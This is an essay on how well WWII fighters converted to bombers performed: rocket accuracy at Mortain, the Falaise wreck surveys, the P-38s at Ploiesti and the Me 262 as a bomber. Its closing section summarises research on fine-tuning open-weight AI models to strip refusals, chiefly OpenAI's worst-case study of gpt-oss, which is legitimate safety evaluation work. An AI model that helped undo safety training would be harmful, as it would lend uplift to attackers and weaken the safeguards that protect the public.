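How much the raids set back Britain's war effort depends on whether it needed the guns and fighters elsewhere. A week after the school bombing, a member of parliament asked Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air secretary, whether he was doing everything possible. Hansard (1943) records his answer that the coast had the most defence that was "consistent with the strategic requirements of the country as a whole". Any further defences would have had to come from some other task. But by 1943 Fighter Command was holding far more squadrons than home defence required, because it was saving them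 for the invasion of France. The Typhoon squadrons had also asked for the patrols, since their aircraft had done poorly on offensive sweeps. The raids therefore set Britain back less than the count of guns and squadrons suggests, though the effect was still large for a force of 28 aircraft.

Germany may have done better to use its fighter-bombers against ships, where Liesendahl's method had worked best. The German navy said it regretted every bomb that did not fall on ships or shipyards. The raids were also becoming more dangerous for the German pilots. On 25 May 1943 radar detected a formation on the far side of the Channel, and British fighters stopped it from bombing Folkestone. Five days later 22 aircraft attacked Torquay and five failed to return. In June the Luftwaffe moved its day fighter-bombers to the Mediterranean, where the Allies were about to invade southern Europe.

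### The P-47 over France

Allied fighter-bombers had an easier time in the air. According to *The U.S. Army Air Forces in World War II*, P-47s with drop tanks were inflicting heavy losses on German fighters by the autumn of 1943, and by the following summer most of the danger to the Allied aircraft came from the ground.

P-47 pilots first learned to strafe, or attack ground targets with guns. In March 1944 Major Glenn Duncan got permission for a trial unit of 16 volunteers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Day After D-Day*. They devised tactics, flew five successful low-level missions and returned to teach their own units. Before the Normandy landings of 6 June, P-47 pilots strafed airfields and other targets on the way home from escort missions, so strafing took little away from escort work.

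After the landings, the P-47s also dive-bombed. The pilot pointed the aircraft at the target, which started the bomb on roughly the right line, and released the bomb before pulling out of the dive. On 8 June, 16 P-47s attacked a column of at least 12 tanks with about 30 bombs and then strafed it. The pilots reported leaving many of the tanks burning.

Finding the target was often as hard as hitting it. *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) describes British tests in 1943 in which fighter pilots with an exact map reference could not see well-camouflaged guns, even while the guns were firing. Few pilots could reliably tell friendly troops from the enemy. The Allied air command concluded that fighter-bombers should attack close to their own troops only in an emergency. Normally they would fly armed patrols well behind the front and attack any trains, lorries or troops they found.

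The Americans made closer attacks practical by putting fighter-bomber pilots with radios into the command tanks of advancing armoured columns to direct the P-47s overhead. These controllers could see what was holding up the column and, as pilots themselves, knew what could be recognised from the air. By September 1944, at the French port of Brest, P-47s were attacking individual houses that stood in the way of the infantry.

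The P-47 units lost about one aircraft in every 100 sorties, much the same rate as the Bf 109s over London. They flew so often that losses mounted quickly. In the summer of 1944 the Ninth Air Force, to which many of the P-47s belonged, lost nearly 23 per cent of its fighters each month. At one loss per 100 sorties, an aircraft that flies 26 times in a month runs about the same risk. Lieutenant Colonel Ben Rimerman told his pilots that a target should be worth the losses they might suffer in attacking it. He said it was foolish to lead a flight across a heavily defended airfield to shoot up one old liaison aircraft.

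### Aiming a Typhoon's rockets

By 1944 the RAF was using the Typhoon for ground attack as well. Many of the Typhoons in Normandy carried eight rockets under the wings. Price, in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy*, calls the rocket a crude weapon. It was an iron pipe three inches across, with a motor inside, four fins at the back and a 60 lb warhead. The motor burned out after about 500 yards and the rocket coasted the rest of the way. A direct hit usually damaged a tank beyond repair, but a near miss usually only showered it with mud.

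If the target was well defended, pilots dived at 60 degrees from about 8,000 feet, fired all eight rockets together at 4,000 feet, about 1,700 yards from the target, and climbed away as fast as possible. If the defences were light, they dived at 25 degrees from 3,500 feet and fired the rockets in quick succession at 1,500 feet, about 1,000 yards away.

In either case the pilot judged the range by eye, and small mistakes had large effects. Price gives these examples:

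| Mistake when firing | Where the rockets landed |
| --- | --- |
| Range wrong by 150 yards | 15 yards short or long |
| Aircraft slipping sideways by 4 degrees | 50 yards to one side, at a range of 1,000 yards |
| Aircraft pulling 2 g | About 30 yards short |
| No allowance for a 20 mph side wind | 33 yards to one side |

The sideways error arose because the fins turned the rocket into the airflow. The rocket therefore followed the aircraft's direction of travel, which was not always where the nose was pointing. A tank is only a few yards across, so any one of these mistakes was enough to miss it. A British study of June 1944, which Copp quotes, found that even under the most favourable conditions average pilots were lucky to put their rockets inside a circle 150 yards across. It concluded that earlier, more hopeful estimates must have come from a few keen and experienced pilots who could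 hit tanks.

Analysts also looked at attacks made in combat in April and May 1944. They put the "50 per cent zone", the area in which half the rockets landed, at 75 yards, and calculated that a salvo of eight had about a 0.7 per cent chance of hitting a tank with an area of 200 square feet. The calculation is easy to reproduce if the zone was a circle with a radius of 75 yards and the rockets fell most thickly in the middle, in the usual bell-shaped pattern. In that case:

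chance of a hit per rocket ≈ 0.69 × (area of the tank ÷ area of the circle)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because the circle contains half the shots. The tank covers about 22 square yards and the circle about 17,700, so each rocket has a 0.087 per cent chance of hitting, and eight together have about a 0.7 per cent chance of at least one hit. The circle's area is proportional to the square of its radius, so a pilot who halved his scatter would have four times the chance of a hit.

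Bombs were less accurate than rockets. In attacks on a viaduct 500 yards long and 8 yards wide, one in 15 rockets hit, compared with one in 82 bombs from fighter-bombers. The RAF therefore had some reason to prefer rockets, though neither weapon was accurate enough for a target the size of a tank.

### The attack at Mortain

Early on 7 August 1944, German armoured divisions attacked near Mortain to cut the supply line of the American forces advancing out of Normandy. Mist protected them from aircraft all morning. When it cleared, the RAF sent its Typhoons against the tanks while American fighters kept German aircraft away. The first squadrons found 50 to 60 tanks and about 200 other vehicles along one road. They hit the front and back of the column to stop it, then attacked the vehicles trapped between. Fresh squadrons arrived every 20 minutes. The Typhoons fired 2,088 rockets that day in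 458 sorties, 294 of them in the Mortain area, and the Germans shot down three of the aircraft.

The pilots claimed 84 tanks destroyed, 35 probably destroyed and 21 damaged. After the Germans retreated, British army and RAF investigators searched the area and found only 43 tanks. By Price's count, ground weapons had destroyed 19 of them, rockets seven and bombs two. German crews had abandoned another 11 intact or blown them up, and the investigators could not explain the remaining four.

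Copp's figures differ slightly. He gives the claim as 89 tanks, and his breakdown of the 43 adds up to only 42. He also credits the two bombed tanks to American aircraft, which would leave the Typhoons with seven. Both historians agree that the investigators credited seven tanks to rockets, so the pilots had claimed about twelve for each of those. Claims for other vehicles also looked doubtful. Pilots reported setting 104 motor vehicles on fire, but the army's team could find only 30 German trucks to examine.

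The RAF could have used its accuracy figures to see that the pilots' claims were too high. The Typhoons fired 2,088 rockets that day, equivalent to 261 salvos of eight. With a 0.7 per cent chance of a hit per salvo, they should have hit about 1.8 tanks. They would have needed 12,000 salvos to hit the 84 they claimed. Price thinks smoke and dust made it almost impossible to judge the damage from the air, and that several pilots probably claimed the same conspicuous tank. Overclaiming was common in other kinds of combat too. British gunners and fighter pilots were credited with shooting down 106 of the tip-and-run raiders of 1942–43, but Goss found that they had shot down 57.

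The investigators nevertheless found seven rocket hits, about four times the 1.8 that the calculation predicts. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, since the chance of seven or more hits would be only about 0.3 per cent. The gap is somewhat wider still, because more than a third of the day's sorties went to other areas. If the rockets were divided in the same proportion, the Typhoons fired about 168 salvos around Mortain and should have hit 1.2 tanks.

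The most likely explanation is that the 0.7 per cent applies to a single tank standing alone. At Mortain the tanks stood in a column, and a rocket that missed one could hit the next. The Germans also had relatively few anti-aircraft guns, so pilots could aim more calmly than usual. Halving the scatter would have raised the expected number from 1.8 to about seven. Some rockets may also have hit tanks that their crews had already left, in which case the investigators credited the Typhoons with tanks that were already out of the battle. Seven is still much closer to the prediction than to the claim.

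According to Copp, the RAF's official reply accepted the facts in the army's report but rejected their use as a basis for changing weapons or tactics. During one exchange, Brigadier Basil Schonland, the army's scientific adviser, suggested that unless fairies had removed the missing tanks from Mortain, it was time to accept the evidence.

### The wrecks at Falaise

The attack at Mortain left the German forces exposed, and by the middle of August they were retreating east from a pocket near Falaise under constant air and artillery attack. Investigators later searched the country between Falaise and the River Seine. They found 667 tanks and other armoured vehicles and 6,656 lorries and cars, and examined a large sample of each to establish why the Germans had lost them. Price gives the results:

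| Cause of loss | Armoured vehicles | Lorries and cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rockets | 14 | 6 |
| Bombs | 4 | 52 |
| Aircraft guns | 21 | 377 |
| Destroyed by their crews | 148 | 27 |
| Abandoned undamaged | 121 | 502 |
| Other causes | 77 | 397 |
| Total examined | 385 | 1,361 |

Rockets accounted for less than 4 per cent of the armoured vehicles. In a smaller area with especially dense wreckage, which the investigators called "the Shambles", rockets and bombs had hit only 11 of 171 armoured vehicles. Aircraft guns destroyed no tanks in the larger sample, and the 21 armoured vehicles attributed to them were scout cars and half-tracks.

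Against lorries, however, guns did more than six times as much damage as bombs and rockets together. A lorry has no armour, so a pilot did not need a direct hit with a large warhead. He could also see where his bullets were landing and correct his aim. The fighters already had these guns for shooting down other aircraft, so they hardly needed converting for one of the most useful jobs in ground attack. By March 1945 the P-47s were carrying fewer bombs and relying more on their machine guns, according to Smithsonian magazine.

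### What the wrecks leave out

Defenders of the fighter-bomber reply that counting wrecks understates its effect, because a tank kept under cover all afternoon takes no part in the attack but leaves no wreck. At Mortain the German tanks left the roads when the Typhoons arrived, which gave American reinforcements time to block their way. A German corps reported that fighter-bombers had stalled its attack since one o'clock. British interrogators found captured tank crews extremely frightened of rockets. The prisoners admitted that a direct hit was unlikely, but they knew that few men would survive one.

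Some physical evidence supports this. After an air attack on a German column at La Baleine, also in Normandy, investigators found few tanks destroyed by rockets and none destroyed by bombs, according to Weapons and Warfare. But they found signs that crews had abandoned or destroyed working vehicles to avoid further attacks. Some of the 11 tanks that crews abandoned or blew up at Mortain may have been lost for the same reason. Even if all 11 were, aircraft would account for 20 of the 43 tanks, less than a quarter of the number pilots claimed.

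During the retreat from Falaise, crews abandoned or destroyed 269 of the 385 armoured vehicles, and Price believes most did so because they had no fuel. Aircraft had destroyed about a third of the sampled lorries, which carried the fuel. They probably caused the loss of others too, because pilots often hit both ends of a convoy and trapped the vehicles in the middle, which searchers then listed as abandoned. Aircraft destroyed 39 armoured vehicles directly. If air attacks caused the lack of fuel in only one in seven of the 269 cases, the indirect losses would about equal the direct ones.

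That share is plausible, but nobody measured it. A retreating army can run out of fuel because of artillery fire, traffic jams or the loss of its depots, and the investigators could not tell these causes apart by looking at a tank without fuel. German testimony also needs care, because German reports blamed aircraft for most of the tanks lost at Mortain, when ground weapons had destroyed more than twice as many as aircraft had. Price suggests that army officers preferred to blame the Luftwaffe for failing to protect them rather than admit that American infantry had stopped them. The infantry had been resisting since dawn, several hours before the first Typhoon appeared.

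The army's investigators took a middle position in the Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946). They wrote that rockets had knocked out a number of tanks at Mortain, caused great confusion and undoubtedly hastened the collapse of the attack. They regretted not having done more to measure panic during the retreat from Falaise, but that would have meant interrogating many more prisoners than they could at the time. Their judgement seems fair. The surveys are strong evidence that fighter-bombers destroyed few tanks. The evidence that the aircraft stopped tanks from moving is weaker, but it comes from several kinds of source and fits the timing of the battle. It does not show that aircraft could have stopped the attack without the infantry.

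Later investigations supported using the Typhoon mainly to frighten enemy troops. A joint army and RAF study, which Copp describes, found that an even chance of hitting a small gun position required 350 rockets, or 44 sorties. By the RAF's planning figures for rocket-armed Typhoons, 44 sorties used about 41 tons of fuel, oil and munitions. The study recommended using Typhoons near the front to lower the enemy's morale and raise the Allied infantry's. The effect on morale did not last, so the infantry had to attack quickly. At Fort Nieulay, near Calais, in September 1944, the Operational Research Group found no damage to equipment that it could attribute to rockets. But the infantry had followed the Typhoons closely and took the fort with little difficulty, even though many of its weapons still worked. Heavy bombers and artillery had also been attacking the defences around Calais, so the rockets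 were probably only part of the reason the fort fell so easily.

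## Bombing that converted fighters could not do

Rockets could drive the defenders of a fort under cover, but they could not break several metres of concrete. The RAF attacked targets like that with the four-engined Lancaster bomber, which could carry the engineer Barnes Wallis's 12,000 lb Tallboy or 22,000 lb Grand Slam bomb. Crews dropped the Tallboy from about 18,000 feet so that it fell fast enough to bury itself in the ground before it exploded. The explosion then shook the foundations of nearby structures. In November 1944 Lancasters used Tallboys to sink the German battleship *Tirpitz*.

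No fighter could have lifted a Tallboy or a Grand Slam. The Grand Slam alone weighed more than a P-47 with full tanks and two 1,000 lb bombs. The heaviest bomb the Germans adapted the Fw 190 to carry weighed a third as much as a Tallboy. Size was also a problem, because a bomb under a fighter's belly has to clear the ground during take-off and the propeller when it falls, and the Tallboy was 21 feet long.

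Even the Lancaster needed bulged bomb-bay doors to carry the Tallboy. For the Grand Slam, engineers removed the doors, took out two gun turrets to save weight and strengthened the undercarriage.

The American B-29 also needed special work before it could drop the atomic bombs of August 1945. Each bomb weighed about 10,000 lb, and the one for Nagasaki was five feet across. Engineers rebuilt the bomb bay, fitted better engines and propellers, and removed most of the armour and every gun turret except the one in the tail. The bombers then flew about 1,500 miles from the island of Tinian to Japan. The crew over Hiroshima released their bomb from about 31,000 feet, which gave them some 43 seconds to turn away before it exploded. These changes were extensive, but the B-29 could already lift heavy loads, fly long distances and bomb from a great height.

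### Aiming and finding the way alone

A bomb released in level flight keeps moving forward at the aircraft's speed while it falls. The crew therefore have to release it well before they reach the target. Ignoring air resistance:

distance from target at release = speed over the ground × √(2 × height ÷ *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 feet per second per second. A bomb released at 200 mph from 20,000 feet falls for 35 seconds and travels almost two miles forward. At release, the target is about 63 degrees below the horizon. A bomb aimer in a glass nose could see it, but the engine and wings blocked a fighter pilot's view. An error of 5 mph in the estimated wind also moves the point of impact about 260 feet.

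A bombsight did this arithmetic, but someone had to set it, keep it on the target and correct the aircraft's course. A fighter pilot would have had to do all three tasks while flying and watching for enemy fighters.

Navigation was another full-time job. The German pilots who landed in Kent in 1943 had lost their way at night on a short sea crossing. In 1945 American P-51s flew from Iwo Jima to Japan, about 750 miles each way over open ocean, and B-29s had to lead them there and back. On 1 June bad weather broke up one of these formations, and the Americans lost 27 of the fighters.

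Navigators also made mistakes. In August 1943, 178 American B-24 bombers attacked the oil refineries at Ploiesti in Romania at low level. The leading crew turned at the wrong landmark and took two groups towards Bucharest. But a bomber at least had a navigator whose job was to notice such errors, and the second group noticed this one and turned back towards the refineries.

### One bomb aimer for a whole formation

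The P-38 had an engine on each side of the pilot and none in front of him, which left space for a second man in the nose. In early 1944 the Americans took the guns out of a few P-38s and replaced them with a glazed compartment for a bombardier (bomb aimer) and his bombsight. Pilots called this version the "Droop Snoot". It led a formation of ordinary P-38s, whose pilots dropped their bombs when they saw the leader drop his.

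One bombardier could aim for dozens of P-38s, which dropped their bombs on the leader's signal, as American heavy bombers often did. But the P-38s had to fly straight and level in close formation during the approach, which made them easier for gunners to hit and gave up the fighter's main advantage. The bombs also fell in a pattern roughly as wide as the formation, which was acceptable for an airfield but not for a bridge. Nor did the method extend the P-38's limited range.

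### P-38s over Ploiesti

On 10 June 1944 the American Fifteenth Air Force, based in southern Italy, sent P-38s to dive-bomb Ploiesti. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Germany got about a quarter of its petroleum from the area. The defenders had about 40 minutes' warning of a raid, enough time to light hundreds of smoke pots and hide the refineries from heavy bombers. Planners hoped that fast, low-flying fighters would arrive before the smoke was thick, or at least that their pilots could see through it from close range.

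The refineries were about 580 miles from the American bases, more than twice as far as a P-38 could normally attack with 2,000 lb of bombs. Each P-38 in the bombing group therefore carried one 1,000 lb bomb and a 300-gallon fuel tank. A full tank held about 1,800 lb of petrol, almost two-thirds of the external load.

Radar and ground observers detected the formation long before it arrived, and smoke already covered the target. Thirty-six P-38s dived on the refineries while 39 others tried to protect them. According to the 1st Fighter Group's *Raport misiune nr. 1039* (1944), a Romanian translation of the escort's mission report, the bombing group made the last turn late and cut across the escort, separating one flight from its squadron. Enemy fighters then attacked the rest of that squadron from above and behind. Another squadron descended to machine-gun a train at Gaesti and met 30 to 40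 German fighters. One pilot from that squadron probably crashed when his wing struck a locomotive.

Fuel was a problem throughout. Four of the escorts circled the target for ten minutes, then had to leave because they were running low. Of the 25 escorts that went on to Romania and survived, eight stopped to refuel on the way home. Those that flew straight back were in the air for six and three-quarter hours, and each pilot did all the flying and navigating himself.

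The Americans lost 23 of the 75 aircraft (31 per cent), 14 from the escort and nine from the bombing group. The B-24s had lost a similar share in their low-level raid the previous August, when 53 of 178 failed to return, according to the U.S. Army's *Flying 8 Balls*. In that raid, though, 440 men were killed and 220 were captured or missing. The single-seat fighter was the better aircraft to risk in this respect, because the 23 lost P-38s carried only one pilot each.

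But the P-38s delivered only thirty-six 1,000 lb bombs, about the load of nine B-17s. Counting the escort, the raid carried 480 lb of bombs per man, compared with 2,000 lb for an unescorted P-38 attacking a nearby target. Heavy bombers carried almost as much per man, so the P-38's advantage of a one-man crew had almost disappeared. Six days later the Fifteenth sent 658 heavy bombers to Vienna with 290 fighters, which works out at about 380 lb per man if each bomber had ten men and 4,000 lb of bombs.

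*The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls the raid "at best" an equivocal success. Captured records showed partial damage to three refineries. At Romana Americana, the intended target, the bombs put one distillation unit out of action for eight days. The Fifteenth went back to heavy bombers. They also struggled with the smoke, but they could return in hundreds and bomb by radar.

The B-24s that flew from Libya to bomb Ploiesti in 1943 also needed extra fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew 1,350 miles each way with additional tanks in the front of the bomb bay. Unlike a converted fighter, a B-24 could give up part of its bomb bay to fuel and still carry a useful load.

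### The Me 262 as a bomber

The Messerschmitt Me 262 was the first jet fighter to enter service. According to Bradsher's *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (2014), it could reach 540 mph at 20,000 feet and was about 100 mph faster than a P-51. In November 1943 Göring asked its manufacturer, Willy Messerschmitt, whether it could carry bombs. Messerschmitt replied that it could carry about a ton and that the design changes would take roughly two weeks, according to *Goering's Big Bungle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008).

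Hitler wanted the Me 262 jet to attack the Allied landings he expected in France. In late May 1944 he learned that none of the aircraft built so far was ready to carry bombs, and he furiously ordered the Luftwaffe to use it only as a bomber. Sharp (2022) writes in *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262* that Messerschmitt had not yet designed bomb racks for the jet or fitted a bombsight. The first nine jet bombers did not leave for France until 20 July, more than six weeks after the landings.

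Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter* describes how mechanics converted the aircraft by removing two of the four cannon and fitting racks under the nose for two 550 lb bombs. Bradsher adds that the aircraft needed extra fuel tanks and that the Luftwaffe had to train pilots and work out new tactics.

The pilot could see little of the ground below him. The enthusiast site Aviation of World War II reports that an engine usually hid the target just before the dive. It also says that if the rear fuel tank was not empty, the nose rose sharply when the pilot dropped the bombs. Messerschmitt considered adding a bomb aimer behind the pilot, but Sharp notes that the bomb aimer would have needed a periscope two metres long to see past the bomb. The company instead chose to have him lie on his stomach in a glass nose. It largely stopped work on this version when Hitler withdrew his order.

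The jet's speed made aiming harder. In trials of level bombing, bombs often landed a mile from the target. Hitler had set a speed limit of 470 mph, at which an aircraft covers a mile in less than eight seconds. At first the Luftwaffe also ordered pilots to stay above 13,000 feet over enemy territory, in case the Allies captured one of the secret engines. By the formula above, a pilot in level flight at that height and speed had to release his bombs about 3.7 miles before the target. Shallow dives gave better results after engineers strengthened the airframe, but Price considers them too inaccurate for targets such as bridges and vehicles. General Karl Koller warned Hitler that most of the bombs would miss the roads. Hitler answered that the roads held so many Allied vehicles that a bomb was sure to hit something.

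Price defends the original idea, arguing that only a jet could have got past the Allied fighters over the Normandy beaches and that attacks on crowded troops did not need much accuracy. He thinks that about fifty Me 262s, attacking repeatedly, might have caused the landing at Omaha Beach to fail. That is possible, since the landing was already in serious trouble. But fifty jets with two bombs each would have dropped only about 25 tonnes at a time. In their largest attack, on 14 February 1945, Me 262s dropped 27 tonnes on British troops near Cleve in 55 sorties spread over a day. They did little damage, and three were lost. A beach under fire was a more vulnerable target, but the comparison suggests that the jets would have had to attack many times, and their engines were too unreliable for that.

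### Did Hitler's order delay the fighter?

After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey blamed the order for delaying production. Nearly all the manufacturers, officials and generals it questioned said the order had appalled them. However, many of them shared responsibility for the failure, which gave them good reason to blame Hitler, who was dead by then.

Bradsher's production figures seem to support the survey. From June to August 1944 the Germans built 102 Me 262s as bombers and only five as fighters. But Price estimates that the order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. He argues that the main obstacle was the engine, which was not ready for mass production until June and even then lasted only about 25 hours. A test unit had 15 of the fighters that summer but could rarely fly more than four. By September more than a hundred fighter airframes still lacked engines.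 The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Me 262* also attributes the major delays to a lack of engines, scarce materials and Allied bombing. In *Goering’s Big Bungle*, Walter Boyne traces the problem to February 1940, when Göring stopped most work on jet engines because he expected the war to be over by 1941.

Sharp disagrees about the engines. He says records from the time show there were enough for every airframe until about December 1944, and he rejects the claim that bombs caused no delay. He also blames Messerschmitt, who persuaded Hitler in 1943 to keep the profitable Bf 109 in production instead of replacing it with the jet. Price and Sharp also disagree about when Hitler withdrew the order, which Price puts in September 1944 and Sharp in November.

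Later events are better evidence than either man's account of the engines. By early January 1945 the Luftwaffe had received more than 500 Me 262s, but it had no day fighter unit ready to fly them in combat. Bad weather, American raids and a shortage of trained pilots were delaying the new units. Even if Sharp's later date is right, two months without the order had not been enough to get a unit ready. The order took aircraft from the fighter force in the summer of 1944, but it was probably not the main reason so few jet fighters reached combat.

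### Purpose-built aircraft had their own problems

Aircraft designed for bombing could be easy to shoot down, so the Me 262 does not show that air forces should have left bombing to them. German fighters and guns destroyed large numbers of Blenheim bombers over France. The Ju 87 Stuka was excellent at dive bombing itself. Its dive brakes held its speed down in a nearly vertical dive, which gave the pilot time to aim, and a swinging arm threw the bomb clear of the propeller. But it was slow and could not defend itself well. This mattered little in Poland and France, where German fighters controlled the air, but the Luftwaffe had to withdraw it from the attack on England. A fighter-bomber was less accurate, but once its pilot had dropped his bombs he could fight or escape.

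The Soviet Il-2 shows what a purpose-built design could do that a conversion could not. Its designers made the front of the fuselage out of armour plate, so the same steel held the aircraft together and protected the crew and engine, whereas the armour added to the Fw 190 F was mostly extra weight. The Il-2 suffered badly from enemy fighters, and the Soviets added a rear gunner in 1942, but they kept it in mass use until the end of the war and built more than 36,000. It was well suited to attacking troops at low level, within range of rifles and machine guns, and Soviet factories could replace the losses.

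The American A-36, the dive-bomber version of the P-51, fell between the two approaches. Its brakes held it to about 390 mph in a dive. The AAF ordered 500, partly because it had money left for attack aircraft but not for fighters. In about 23,000 sorties, 177 A-36s were lost to enemy action, a loss rate of less than 0.8 per cent. That is slightly lower than the P-47's rate in France, although the two aircraft faced different defences. The AAF still ordered no more, because an ordinary fighter with bomb racks could also escort bombers to Germany.

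### When conversion worked

A conversion was most likely to succeed when bombing used something the fighter had to spare. The P-47 had spare engine power, and the Me 262 had spare speed, which helped it reach the target but made its bombing less accurate.

The target also had to be within the aircraft's limits. A fighter could fly further by carrying fuel instead of bombs, and a formation could borrow a bombardier, but each workaround gave up some of the fighter's advantages. If a target required a 12,000 lb bomb, no workaround would let a fighter carry one.

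Control of the air made both conditions easier to meet. A loaded fighter was slow, and its pilot might have to drop his bombs early to defend himself. Where the enemy still had many fighters, some aircraft also had to fly as escorts, which is why more than half of the P-38s sent to Ploiesti carried no bombs. In Normandy, where the Allies controlled the air, most P-47 pilots could concentrate on ground targets.

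By 10 August 1944 American fighters had worn down the German and Romanian squadrons. That day the Fifteenth Air Force made better use of a P-38 at Ploiesti by sending it alone, 20 minutes ahead of 414 heavy bombers, to radio back the weather, the wind and the position of the smoke. The bomber commanders switched to the refineries that their crews could see, and put 210 bombs on one of them.

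## Retraining an AI model for a harmful task: measured costs and gains

A ground crew could hang bombs on a P-47 because the engine had power to spare, but the crew could not make the engine more powerful. Someone who fine-tunes an AI model for a harmful task faces a similar limit. They may want the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or to do things it could not do before. The costs of these two changes can be very different.

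Training a model to comply with harmful requests can take little effort, because the knowledge it was trained to withhold is usually still in its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe the cost and effort of changing an open-weight model's behaviour as minimal in *Beyond the Binary*.

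Making a model more capable means giving it something it lacks, such as expert knowledge missing from public text or practice at long, complicated tasks. The developer has usually already spent heavily on the model's general ability, so few easy improvements are left for an outsider.

A model may therefore be of little use even after it stops refusing harmful requests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests of one such model, which was medium-sized and open-weight. Testers asked it how to make chemical, radiological and explosive weapons at home. The answers looked realistic, but none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon or added anything to what is already on the web.

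### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI measured both changes before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the retrained models. Other developers had usually reported how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model can do once someone has altered it.

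The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on it. To represent this attacker, the researchers used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers could match that system.

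They wanted to know whether retraining would bring gpt-oss up to what OpenAI calls "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. By then OpenAI was treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not OpenAI's most capable system in that field.

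### Biology scores rose, mostly through compliance and browsing

Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers then tried to make it better at biology, partly by training it to use a web browser more effectively.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives some of the experts' scores on the four main tests, shown in the table below. "Tacit knowledge" means things that people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work.

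| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
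| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The largest change was in the long answers. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts. Much of that gain came from making the model willing to answer. The other tests are a better measure of ability because they contained mostly harmless questions, which the released model seldom refused. The retrained model still scored below the experts on both tests of finding errors in laboratory work. The researchers had particularly targeted this skill because early trials showed that the model lagged furthest behind in it.

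The retrained model's clearest lead over the other open-weight models was on the unpublished procedures, but the original gpt-oss had that lead too, so it did not depend on retraining. The tacit knowledge result is also less striking than it looks, because o3 scored highest on that test in the model card, which used the final release version instead of a slightly earlier one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a gap of 1.2 percentage points between gpt-oss and OpenAI's leading hosted model, and a difference of about a point in either direction means little.

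SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

### Cybersecurity scores barely moved

For cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. They also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry out its steps in the right order. They expected a human professional could complete all five.

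Retraining raised the model's score on the professional-level challenges by an amount small enough to be chance, leaving it three points below o3. No model succeeded in any of the simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when they gave the models hints, while the model card reports none even with hints. The results may differ because the tests used different versions of gpt-oss.

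Removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web had helped most in biology, but they were of little use in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The retrained model did not try to browse the web in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent.

Most of the failures came from how the model worked through tasks and had little to do with cybersecurity itself. The model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, underused hints and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was its general ability to work through long tasks with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in that skill, so the researchers were not surprised that more cybersecurity practice added little.

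The researchers tried several other ways to improve the result, and none gained more than four percentage points. Repeating the attempt improved the result only slowly, since a model that fails once is likely to fail the same way again. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of a program might accept that, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

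### How close this came to the worst case

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The outside reviews matter because OpenAI wanted to release the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the method, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 working days. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

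The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. Their specialised training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills. They used simple scaffolds, although earlier work had found more elaborate ones improve results. They also did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. "Worst case" therefore overstates what they measured, though most attackers would have worse training methods than OpenAI's.

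The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction, so it may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss and gave it a browser, while they tested the other models mostly as released. The other models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several points.

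### Stronger open-weight models in 2026

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had become much better at cyberattacks without any malicious retraining, as developers improved them for ordinary work. The study's finding that general skill was the bottleneck implies that this could happen.

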